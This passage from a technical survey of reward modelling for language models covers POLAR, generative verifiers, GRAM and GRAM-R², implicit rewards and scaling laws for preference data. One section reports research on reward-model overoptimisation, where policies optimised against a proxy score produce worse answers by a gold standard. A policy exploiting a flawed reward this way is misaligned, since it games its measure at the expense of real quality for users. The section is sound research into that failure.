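Here p(y | x) is the probability of text y after opening x, and p(y) is its probability in general. The natural log of their ratio, called pointwise mutual information, measures how closely a text is tied to its opening. If a correct solution is 1,000 times as likely after a certain maths problem as it is elsewhere, it scores ln 1,000, or 6.9. An incorrect solution may be rarer overall, but if it is also 1,000 times as likely after that problem, it gets the same score. The model therefore learns to match solutions to problems without learning whether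 the solutions are correct.

Their experiments with images support this. A scoring layer that learned to reject captions of other images reached 99% accuracy in training, then did worse on a preference benchmark than the untrained network. It learned much more when the rejected captions were correct ones with small factual edits. With the network frozen and 15,000 pairs, training on these edits beat training on a curated preference set by 3 to 5 points, although the curated pairs gained 11 points once the network could change. Comparisons without human labels can thus teach something about quality if the two answers differ mainly in quality. The splitting experiment on web text also supports this, since harder false continuations produced better reward models.

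When Fan and colleagues ran Skywork's 8B V2 model, which had learned to judge answers, on a sample of their web text, it scored true continuations about 4 points above false ones on average. This is some evidence that judging answers and recognising continuations are overlapping abilities. However, the method depends on a model that has learned to recognise continuations also being able to judge answers, which this result doesn't establish.

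POLAR faces a similar problem with authorship. Two policies differ in style, length and typical mistakes as well as in quality, and any of these differences can reveal which policy wrote an answer. Li and colleagues trained a scoring layer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on a benchmark of multimodal preferences, below chance, and in best-of-n it consistently picked captions with more invented details. POLAR's reference and its human rankings should prevent such a complete failure. But in best-of-n and GRPO, one policy writes all the candidates, so what POLAR learned about authorship can rank them only by how closely each resembles the work of whoever wrote the reference.

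Human labels don't remove this shortcut. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of reward models for generated video, reports that knowing which two generators made a pair of clips is enough to predict 74% to 78% of the labels in preference benchmarks. VideoReward, a model trained on human preferences, underrated two generators missing from its training data and overrated two that were present. A model trained on pairs the researchers constructed, without human preference labels, beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on one benchmark and trailed it by 1.7 to 5.2 points on three others.

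*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, without step labels or checks of the final answers. The model is competitive with ones trained on expert annotations. Its training signal came from a language model's own scoring. The method therefore relies on judgement that ordinary pretraining had already produced, unlike methods that learn to judge by matching passages or authors.

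Cheap labels from language models weaken the cost argument for such methods. Fan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could write and label the pairs in ten public preference datasets, about 849,000 pairs, for roughly $5,700. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, POLAR's pretraining stage would cost $160,000, excluding the cost of the text it trained on. Human labels are far more expensive than GPT-4o's, but a developer who accepts labels from language models could buy a great many of them for the cost of POLAR's pretraining.

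## Reward models that generate text

Discriminative reward models are language models whose text-generating output layer has been removed. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) object that this leaves the network's ability to generate text unused. They think a reward model should keep predicting the next token and give its verdict as one of those tokens. The model can then write out its reasons before the verdict, and developers can train it on unlabelled answers with the same loss and output layer.

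### From a verdict to a score

Zhang and colleagues' model reads one solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes". Other generative reward models read two answers and predict "A" or "B". Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, turn that prediction into a conventional score by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula:

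r(x, y) − r(x, reference) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that answer y beats a reference answer. GRAM uses p itself as the score, which ranks answers in the same order as the logarithmic score. But when p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, GRAM's score rises by 0.09 and the logarithmic score by 2.4, so an overconfident prediction influences training much more with the logarithmic score.

Answer order matters because some models favour one position. Suppose a model gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, whatever the two answers are. A new answer then scores 0.7 when placed first and 0.3 when placed second. GRAM averages the two scores to get 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. Averaging removes a constant bias, but not one that varies with the content, and it doubles the computation. Position bias is also a problem when building training data. *Rewarding Creativity*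 (2026), which describes a reward model for stories, keeps a synthetic label only if several language models agree on it and none of them changes its choice when the answers swap places.

Finding the best of n answers also takes more work. Wang and colleagues either compare every answer with one randomly chosen reference or keep a running winner and compare it with each remaining answer. The second method needs n − 1 comparisons, and its result can depend on the order of the answers if the model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Mahan and colleagues see an advantage in not having to assume that every answer has a fixed score, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning still need a consistent ranking.

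### Verifiers that write out their checks

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to recognise correct solutions. They combined two next-token losses:

loss = verification loss + λ × solution loss

The first term of the loss trains the model to judge solutions correctly, and the second trains it to write correct solutions. On every task, the joint loss gave better verification than training on verification alone (λ = 0), although too much solution data made verification worse. The OpenAI verifiers of 2021 benefited from a similar combination. Learning to verify also improved the solutions the model wrote, which suggests that the two tasks share something a model can learn.

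Predicting "Yes" or "No" directly worked about as well as a discriminative verifier, or slightly better. The gains were larger when the model wrote a step-by-step check first. For the maths tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct solution and wrote the checks used in training, and the team discarded those that reached the wrong verdict. Filtering alone would have kept many checks with poor reasoning, since a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. At test time, the verifier wrote 32 checks of each solution and averaged the probabilities of "Yes".

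One problem concerns a man who replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services, two of which cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution uses $10 as the price of both services together instead of the price of each, so it gets a discounted total of $8 instead of $16. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct, while the verifier that wrote out its checks gave it 0.0015.

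The average improvement is much smaller than in this example. The next table covers verifiers trained only on school maths. It shows the percentage of problems they solved in four subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Subject | No verifier | Discriminative verifier | Verifier with written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school maths | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
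| College maths | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

In their summary, Zhang and colleagues report that the abstract algebra result rose from 37.9% to 53.5%, but the discriminative verifier accounts for 12.1 of those 15.6 points. The written checks helped more on harder subjects, which fits the idea that reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems better than a learned score does. They also take far more compute. Choosing among 32 solutions with 32 checks each requires 1,024 checks per problem, although on college maths even a single check per solution beat the discriminative verifier.

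The two verifiers differed in their training data as well as in the form of their output. The discriminative verifier learned from right-or-wrong labels, while the generative verifier also learned from explanations written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model. The results are therefore at least as much evidence for richer supervision as for next-token prediction.

### Reasoning from the model itself

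Mahan and colleagues, at SynthLabs and Stanford, tried to train a reward model without a stronger teacher. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared two answers, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict, which counted as right if it matched the recorded preference. They trained one version to imitate only the reasoning that led to right verdicts. A better version used DPO to make that reasoning more probable relative to reasoning that led to wrong verdicts.

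The training data were about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Without training, the chat model ranked 52.3% of held-out pairs correctly when it gave only a verdict and 67.8% when it reasoned first. The ranking loss, verdict-only training and the DPO version all reached about 73% to 74%. On RewardBench 1, which was out-of-distribution, the DPO version scored 81.9%, verdict-only training 78.9% and the untrained model with reasoning 77.8%. Training the chat model to imitate successful reasoning barely changed its results on either test.

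These figures include a majority vote over 32 pieces of reasoning, which added 3.8 points on RewardBench 1. If the DPO version gained the same amount, it would have scored about 78% with a single piece of reasoning, no better than a bare verdict. Much of the measured advantage on this test would then come from the extra computation at scoring time.

The benefit was clearer after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. The model trained with the ranking loss did better in-distribution, scoring around 94% against 90.2% for the DPO version. But on the reasoning part of RewardBench 1, the DPO version scored 87.2%, compared with 76.6% for the untrained judge, 70.8% for the verdict-only model and below 50% for the model with the ranking loss. Training on bare verdicts from a narrow dataset had apparently made the model a worse judge than it was before, much as the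 regularisation experiments would predict.

Training on reasons written by another model did not work as well. A version trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench 1. Another version, trained on justifications written after the recorded verdict was known, matched the DPO version in-distribution but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench 1. Mahan and colleagues suspect that such text differs too much from what the model would write itself, so the model reproduces it on familiar pairs but does poorly on new ones.

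### GRAM's two stages

None of these methods uses answers that nobody has labelled. Wang and colleagues added a stage for that purpose in GRAM. The model reads a prompt x and learns to write two answers to it, y₁ and y₂:

loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text. Ordinary instruction tuning has one correct answer per prompt, so it uses only the first term. The second term trains the model to predict another answer given the first, so it has to learn how answers to the same prompt vary. Neither answer is treated as better, and swapping them gives more varied examples. The second stage trains the model to predict preference labels, with label smoothing.

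The main experiments used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, with one training pass in each stage. The dataset is labelled, so Wang and colleagues hid the labels during the first stage to simulate unlabelled data. Developers could generate unlabelled pairs cheaply with a language model, but answers selected for a preference dataset may be better training material than a random sample.

Removing the first stage from the 8B model lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 1 by 3.9 points. Keeping the stage but training only on the first answer lowered it by 1.9 points, so training on the first answer provided about half the benefit and adding the second provided the rest. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of unlabelled data, with the largest gains in the first 200,000 pairs.

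The researchers also tested a model trained only on the first stage, without any preference labels. It often failed to give a verdict, so they appended "#Preferred" to the input to force one, and they report that its accuracy was then comparable to the other versions'. Mahan and colleagues had measured 60.6% on RewardBench 1 for the same starting network when it gave only a verdict, without further training. The first stage may therefore have taught the model something about judging, but the forced format could explain part of the difference. Testing the starting network with the same suffix would settle this.

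### Adapting to a new task

Wang and colleagues hoped that a pretrained reward model would need few labels for each new task. They fine-tuned GRAM on human-labelled comparisons of summaries from the 2020 summarisation work. With 3,000 pairs, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000 pairs.

The reduction applies only to labels for the new task. GRAM had already trained on general labelled pairs in its second stage, so it used far more than 3,000 labels in total. Some of these pairs were about summarisation, and the team removed them for a later experiment. GRAM had therefore probably trained on labelled summaries before it began to adapt.

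That later experiment gives better evidence for the first stage because it left out the general labels. Each model trained on 5,000 labelled summarisation pairs, and the models differed only in the unlabelled data used before that.

| Unlabelled data in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, summarisation removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summarisation | 71.6% |
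| 100,000 summarisation pairs | 74.7% |

Training on text from other subjects improved accuracy by 10.9 points, and text from the same task added another 7.3. The language-modelling training ended before the model saw any labels, which helps to separate the effect of pretraining from that of regularisation. If this training only preserved general features, the subject of the text should have mattered less.

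The size of the gain is less certain, because the model without pretraining was barely better than guessing. The baselines used batches of 256 pairs, so 5,000 pairs allow only about 20 updates per pass. A general chat model may need more than that to learn to give usable verdicts. A model trained for longer on the same 5,000 labels, with early stopping, would be a stronger baseline.

### Self-training with reasons

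GRAM learns from unlabelled answers but doesn't give reasons for its verdicts. Its successor, described in *GRAM-R²*, learns to write reasons using unlabelled pairs of answers. This requires a second language model, the preference-proving model, which takes a prompt, two answers and a verdict, and writes a justification for the verdict. It learned to do this from 40,500 comparisons in HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their choices. It needs less training data than a reward model because it is given the verdict and only has to justify it.

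Training the reward model then has four steps:

1. The preference-proving model writes reasons for a million existing labelled pairs, and the reward model learns to produce both the reasons and the labels.
2. The reward model judges 750,000 pairs without labels, and the team keeps the 500,000 verdicts with the highest confidence.
3. The preference-proving model writes reasons for those verdicts, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set. Steps 2 and 3 run three times, with new pairs each time.
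4. The reward model trains on the human explanations in HelpSteer3.

For each verdict, the preference-proving model writes four candidate justifications, and the team scores them with

score = −log π(z | s, l) / log π(z)

where z is the justification, s the prompt with its answers, and l the verdict. Suppose a justification has a log-probability of −50 in context and −100 alone. Its score is −0.5. A vague one with −50 in context and −60 alone scores −0.83, so the team prefers the first. This selects reasons that belong to the particular pair over stock phrases that would fit any pair.

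The finished 8B model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative model trained only on the million labelled pairs. A version that trained on its own verdicts without writing reasons scored 80.4%, and one that wrote its own reasons during self-training, without the preference-proving model, scored 84.1%. Unlabelled pairs alone thus seem to have added little, and reasons accounted for most of the improvement.

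As in Mahan and colleagues' work, the source of the reasons mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them. In a smaller test with 100,000 labelled pairs, the reward model scored 64.7% on RM-Bench when it learned from GPT-4o's reasons and 74.3% when it learned from those of a trained 14B model. It scored 72.6% with reasons from a preference-proving model built on Llama-3.1-8B, its own starting network, and 69.3% with reasons from one built on the similar-sized Qwen3-8B. These results fit the suspicion that a model learns best from text close to its own, although the trained models had also seen how human annotators explain their choices and GPT-4o had not.

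The unlabelled pairs came from StackExchange, whose votes WorldPM used as labels. The team ignored those votes and relied on the reward model's verdicts. The experiments don't compare a model trained on the votes with one trained on the self-generated verdicts, with reasons in both cases, so they don't show which signal is more useful.

### Whether reasoning can replace labels

One result suggests that it can to some extent. Without the million labelled pairs, the self-trained model scored 82.6%, higher than the 79.2% of the model that had those labels but gave no reasons. However, the reasons came from a 14B model trained on human explanations, so the 8B model was partly learning from a larger one.

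The benefit also depends on the task. The table gives RM-Bench accuracies from *GRAM-R²*, including those for RM-R1, a reasoning reward model that also learned from written reasons.

| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, verdict only, one million labels | 74.8 | 81.1 | 72.5 | 88.6 | 79.2 |
| 8B, with reasons and unlabelled pairs | 76.0 | 89.8 | 80.6 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
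| RM-R1, 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |

Reasons and unlabelled pairs raised accuracy by about eight points each in maths, code and safety, but by only 1.2 points in chat. A model can work through a proof or check a request against a safety rule, but reasoning helps less when the right choice depends on a remembered fact or on taste. Mahan and colleagues likewise found that reasoning had no in-distribution advantage over the ranking loss on UltraFeedback's general preferences. Reasoning therefore seems to replace labels best where a model can check the answer, and those are also the areas where developers most often have other ways to check it.

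Large sets of labels can still give better results than reasoning. Skywork's V2 model, which uses the same Llama network and was trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 92.8 on RM-Bench without generating any text. On JudgeBench it scored 80.0, compared with 81.0 for the self-trained model. The two models differ in much more than whether they generate reasoning, so these scores give only a rough estimate of how many labels reasoning can replace.

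Some developers want to improve judgements by using more computation when the model scores an answer. One example is DeepSeek-GRM, introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the model writes principles and critiques for an answer, and several attempts can be filtered and then combined by voting. Voting had a small effect in *GRAM-R²*, where sixteen votes raised the 8B model's scores from 85.7% to 86.1% on RM-Bench and from 81.0% to 81.6% on JudgeBench.

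Reasoning models also depend on labels to correct them. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the model first imitates demonstrations and then trains with GRPO, receiving a binary reward for whether its verdict matches the recorded preference. It can try many lines of reasoning on one pair, so it gets more practice from each label. But the label records only which story was preferred, so bad reasoning that happens to pick the right story gets full reward.

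### Rewards from the probability of an answer

A language model can also serve as a reward model without generating a verdict. The reward then depends on how much more probable an answer is under the model than under a reference model, as in the equation behind POLAR. DPO trains this implicit reward on preference pairs.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), by researchers at Princeton and the University of Illinois, compares implicit reward models with discriminative ones. The two can be trained from the same starting network with the same data and loss, differing only in how they compute the score. The implicit models still tend to generalise worse, especially out of distribution. The paper attributes this to their heavier reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens, and supports the explanation with theory and experiments.

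This is plausible because an implicit model computes an answer's score from its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. Training on a pair therefore changes the probabilities of the particular words in it, and an answer that makes the same point in other words may benefit much less. A discriminative model computes its score from the hidden state after the whole answer, where different wordings can have similar representations.

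Implicit reward models keep their pretrained form completely and do worse, which is a serious objection to the general claim that reward models should keep that form. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to models that generate verdicts. In a standard language model, the difference between the raw scores for "A" and "B" is a linear function of the last hidden state. A model that generates only a verdict therefore computes its judgement much as a discriminative one does, except that its output layer starts with pretrained weights instead of random ones. This distinction fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which verdict-only verifiers matched or slightly beat discriminative ones and outperformed verifiers trained with DPO.

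*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats human-written text as expert behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. The method adds a term to next-token training that links the values of successive steps, so the model learns from whole sequences rather than from each token separately. The paper reports signs that the extracted rewards could make reward functions more robust by bringing supervised and preference-based training closer together. However, it mainly concerns fine-tuning language models on demonstrations, so it is indirect evidence about judging answers.

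A simpler way to get a reward from a pretrained language model is to prompt it to say which answer is better. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, a chat model with no further training that reasoned before answering beat a reward model trained on UltraInteract with the ranking loss on every part of RewardBench 1 they reported. The pretrained network's judgement was more useful in this comparison than tens of thousands of narrow labels, but only when the model generated text.

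## How much each further comparison adds

If adding labelled comparisons brings little, a developer has more reason to try other sources of learning, such as written explanations or unlabelled text. Researchers have plotted the returns to comparisons since 2020, first as accuracy on held-out pairs and later as the quality of the answers a reward model selects. Both measures rise slowly with more data.

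### Accuracy per doubling

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Using eight times as many comparisons therefore raised accuracy by a little over three points.

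These steps are small partly because people disagree about summaries. On a sample of the comparisons, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The 6.7B reward model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single person. Accuracy has limited room to rise above that level, so the model may still have more to learn even if the curve flattens.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar trend at Anthropic. They fitted this formula to their helpfulness comparisons:

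accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage points of accuracy, close to the 2020 figure, and doubling the model size adds 0.5. A model with 100 billion parameters would rank 72% of pairs correctly after training on 80,000 comparisons and would need about 17 million to reach 80%. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since the main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons.

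The formula doesn't hold for other data. When the same team trained on the 2020 summary comparisons, accuracy followed no simple trend, and behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and finds that the benefit of size depends on the dataset. For example, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgements, gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparisons. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide across different sources, which is consistent with Skywork gaining nothing from 12 million uncurated pairs.

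### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A reward model's accuracy is an average over pairs, whereas best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour the answers it scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues saw the effect of this when they optimised policies more and more strongly against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preferences.

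Measuring this effect precisely takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. The OpenAI team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score, which they treated as the measure of true quality.

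They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, they used a formula that also appears in the 2020 summarisation work:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula above, let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has probability density n × u^(n−1), and the formula is the average logarithm of that density. It gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

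The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy always writes the same answer, choosing the best of n copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero however large n is.

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gold reward R followed two simple curves:

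best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and β sets how soon it turns down, with the peak at d = α/(2β). The team chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement.

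One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gold scores for single prompts are erratic, and in this case they were also doubtful measures of quality. The experiment measures departures from one gold model's scores, and departures from human judgment may differ.

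α and β changed smoothly enough with proxy size for the team to predict peak rewards, but it found no equally clean pattern for dataset size. More comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation only above a threshold of about 2,000. With fewer than that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold, although the team noted that this contradicted some of its internal results.

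Gao and colleagues also checked whether proxies trained on small datasets did poorly only because they received too few training updates. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 from guessing. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The proxies therefore improved much more from new comparisons than from repeated ones.

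Additional comparisons can't fix every error equally well. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting high scores then selects partly for noise, and the gold reward rises by only a fraction of the increase in the proxy score:

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

Under this model, the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the training data, where a cue such as length no longer correlates with quality. Ten times as many comparisons of ordinary answers would reduce the noise but might still include few of the unusual answers that an optimised policy produces.

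How much a comparison adds depends on which answers it compares as well as on how many comparisons came before it. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons of the policy's newest answers about once a week and retrained both the reward model and the policy. Human judges preferred the resulting assistants, and controlled experiments with datasets of equal size supported the result.

### A ceiling on the gain from comparisons

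In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT study the law for dataset size that Gao and colleagues could not find. They start from a deliberately simple model with a large stock of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt.

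A dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of answers, which someone chose without knowing their rewards. A policy uses this dataset to pick a relevant answer. Its average KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards can be at most K. The gain Δ is the average true reward of the answers it picks, minus μ. For any method of learning from the comparisons,

Δ ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

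The proof has separate parts for K and M, and the smaller limit applies.

The limit from K uses a general inequality between two probability distributions P and Q. For any quantity f, its average under P is at most KL(P, Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Take P as the outcome under the informed policy, Q as the outcome under the starting policy, and f as t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The starting policy ignores rewards, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

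Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. All other answers have an expected gain of zero, because the data contain no information about them. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those compared, or fall back on an uncompared one. On average 2pM of the compared answers are relevant, and the expected highest reward among that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the 1 accounts for the uncompared answer.

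This argument would still hold if the policy had access to the exact reward of every compared answer. The logarithm therefore comes from the rarity of very good answers, not from the small amount of information in each label. With a perfect judge, choosing the best of 1,000 random answers gains 3.24σ on average, and choosing the best of 10,000 gains 3.85σ.

The following figures assume that every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and that K is large enough not to matter.

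| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | Increase from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 12% |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 10% |
| 3 million | 5.59σ | 8% |
| 30 million | 5.98σ | 7% |

The percentages fall gradually, but each step takes ten times as many comparisons as the one before. An additional comparison raises the ceiling about 1,300 times less when the dataset is growing from 3 million to 30 million comparisons than when it is growing from 3,000 to 30,000.

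Reaching these ceilings would also require extreme optimisation. At 300,000 comparisons, K limits the gain unless it is at least 13.3, which by the best-of-n formula means choosing among about 1.6 million answers. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

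A ceiling alone would not show that comparisons can actually deliver such gains. The team therefore constructs a dataset that comes close. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, or 774 answers for 300,000 comparisons, which gives a complete ranking. A policy that picks the highest-ranked relevant answer achieves a gain that approaches

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M))))

as M and K grow. With p = 1 and K large, this is the ceiling divided by about √2, so it grows by the same percentages. Noisy labels don't change the rate of growth, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

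### Testing the law on real reward models

Aouad and colleagues followed Gao's design with newer and larger models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-parameter chat model, and paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number by adding prompts with all 300 of their comparisons.

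They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For each training size, they recorded the largest average gain in gold reward at any n. They fitted four formulas for how this gain grows with M, each with its own intercept and slope. For the 0.6B proxy trained on labels without noise, the formula using √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

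With noiseless labels, the √log M fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation at each of the three proxy sizes. For the two smaller proxies, the team also drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed about a third of the labels, but the fit still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. Results were almost the same when the team replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

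The experiment rules out anything close to proportional growth over this range, but it doesn't firmly establish whether growth follows √log M or log M. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies and found no clear difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Neither curve predicts a plateau, since going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the gain observed between 600 and 300,000 if growth follows √log M, and 74% if it follows log M.

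The free intercepts also mean the fits test the shape of the law, not the height of the ceiling. The 10% step in the table above applies to the theoretical ceiling, and the measured gains can grow by a different percentage.

The experiment's design may also affect the curve's shape. Larger datasets always had more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so the curve combines the effect of more comparisons with that of more varied questions. Most preference datasets have only a few pairs per prompt, and the 300th comparison for one prompt probably teaches a model less than the first comparison for a new one. Training updates also increased with the data, from one in the smallest run to 500 in the largest, because each update used 600 comparisons. Some of the early improvement may come from the additional updates, although Gao's test with repeated data suggests that fresh comparisons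 matter more.

The most serious limitation is that all the labels came from one reward model, which applies the same standard every time, whereas people differ in what they prefer. The team also used the gold scores to find the best n, which a developer couldn't do because the true reward is unknown. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

### Why slow returns do not favour pretraining

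In the MIT model, neither an answer's text nor the rewards of other answers give any information about that answer's reward, so by assumption unlabelled text can't help. A real reward model starts from a pretrained network, so it can generalize what it learns from one comparison to answers it has never seen.

Every test answer was new, and the theory gives answers outside the dataset an expected gain of zero, so read literally it predicts no improvement on the 128 test prompts. The proxies improved only because they generalised. The close fit therefore supports the formula as a description of the results more than it supports the mechanism in the proof. Aouad and colleagues describe the connection between the theory and the experiment as an analogy, and they treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

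Ordinary pretraining can take a model past the theoretical ceiling. With no comparisons (M = 0), the ceiling is zero because the policy has no information about rewards. Yet before any preference training, Mahan and colleagues' chat model judged answers with well above chance accuracy when it reasoned first. That ability came from sources the theory excludes, so the theorem doesn't limit what an additional pretraining stage could contribute, nor is it evidence that such a stage would contribute anything.

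A pretraining stage could enter the formula through p. If the stage made each comparison useful for ten times as many prompts, p would rise from 0.1 to 1. Because the ceiling depends only on the product pM, this would have the same effect as ten times as many comparisons, or about 10% at 300,000 comparisons. A stage that directly taught the model which answers are good could do more, but the formula has no term for that.

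Other training signals also have diminishing returns, including WorldPM's forum votes and POLAR's comparisons between policies. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than language-model pretraining, even though larger and more diverse datasets improved their reward models. Their conclusion is about the return on computing power across the whole RLHF process, so it doesn't show that a reward model would improve faster with a pretraining objective of its own.

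The price of a comparison also affects whether slow returns justify another method. At the price Fan and colleagues estimate for GPT-4o labels, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would cost about $18,000, which many developers would pay for a modest improvement. Developers who need careful human labels, which cost more, have a much stronger reason to look for another method.

Bai and colleagues put all their reward models through the 2021 forum pretraining before fitting Anthropic's 2022 curve, so the curve gives a rough indication of how a pretraining stage affects these returns. Their models still gained only about one point per doubling of human comparisons, almost the same as OpenAI's summary models, which had no such stage. The tasks and labels differ too much for a precise comparison, but the forum stage evidently didn't prevent slow returns in Anthropic's models. If it helped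 them, it probably raised accuracy at every dataset size or reduced the number of labels needed at the start.

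## Whether the advantage shrinks as labelled data grows

A pretraining stage can help a reward model either by substituting for a fixed number of labelled pairs or by helping the model learn more from every pair. These two effects look alike until the labelled dataset is large.

### Two predictions

Suppose each doubling of the labelled pairs adds one point of accuracy, roughly the rate that OpenAI and Anthropic measured. If a pretraining stage is worth 100,000 labelled pairs, its effect on a model trained with D labelled pairs is

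gain = log₂((D + 100,000) / D)

If a reward model gains one point each time its preference data doubles, a pretraining-style stage worth a fixed 100,000 extra pairs adds 3.9 points at 7,000 pairs, 1.0 at 100,000 and 0.2 at 800,000. Growing preference datasets would then gradually make the stage unnecessary. If the stage instead makes each pair as useful as four, it is worth two doublings and adds two points at every size, so developers should keep it however many labels they have.

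The gain from an earlier pretraining-style stage can shrink even when the model couldn't have learned the same things from the labels alone. On an easy test, models with and without that stage may both score close to perfect. Fine-tuning on many labelled pairs can also erase part of what the model learned in the earlier stage, in which case the remedy would be a different way of fine-tuning.

The regularisation experiments loosely fit the first prediction. On one test, the benefit of adding the text loss fell from 8.4 points with 40,000 preference pairs to 6.4 points with 400,000. Checking the prediction more rigorously would require a wider range of dataset sizes.

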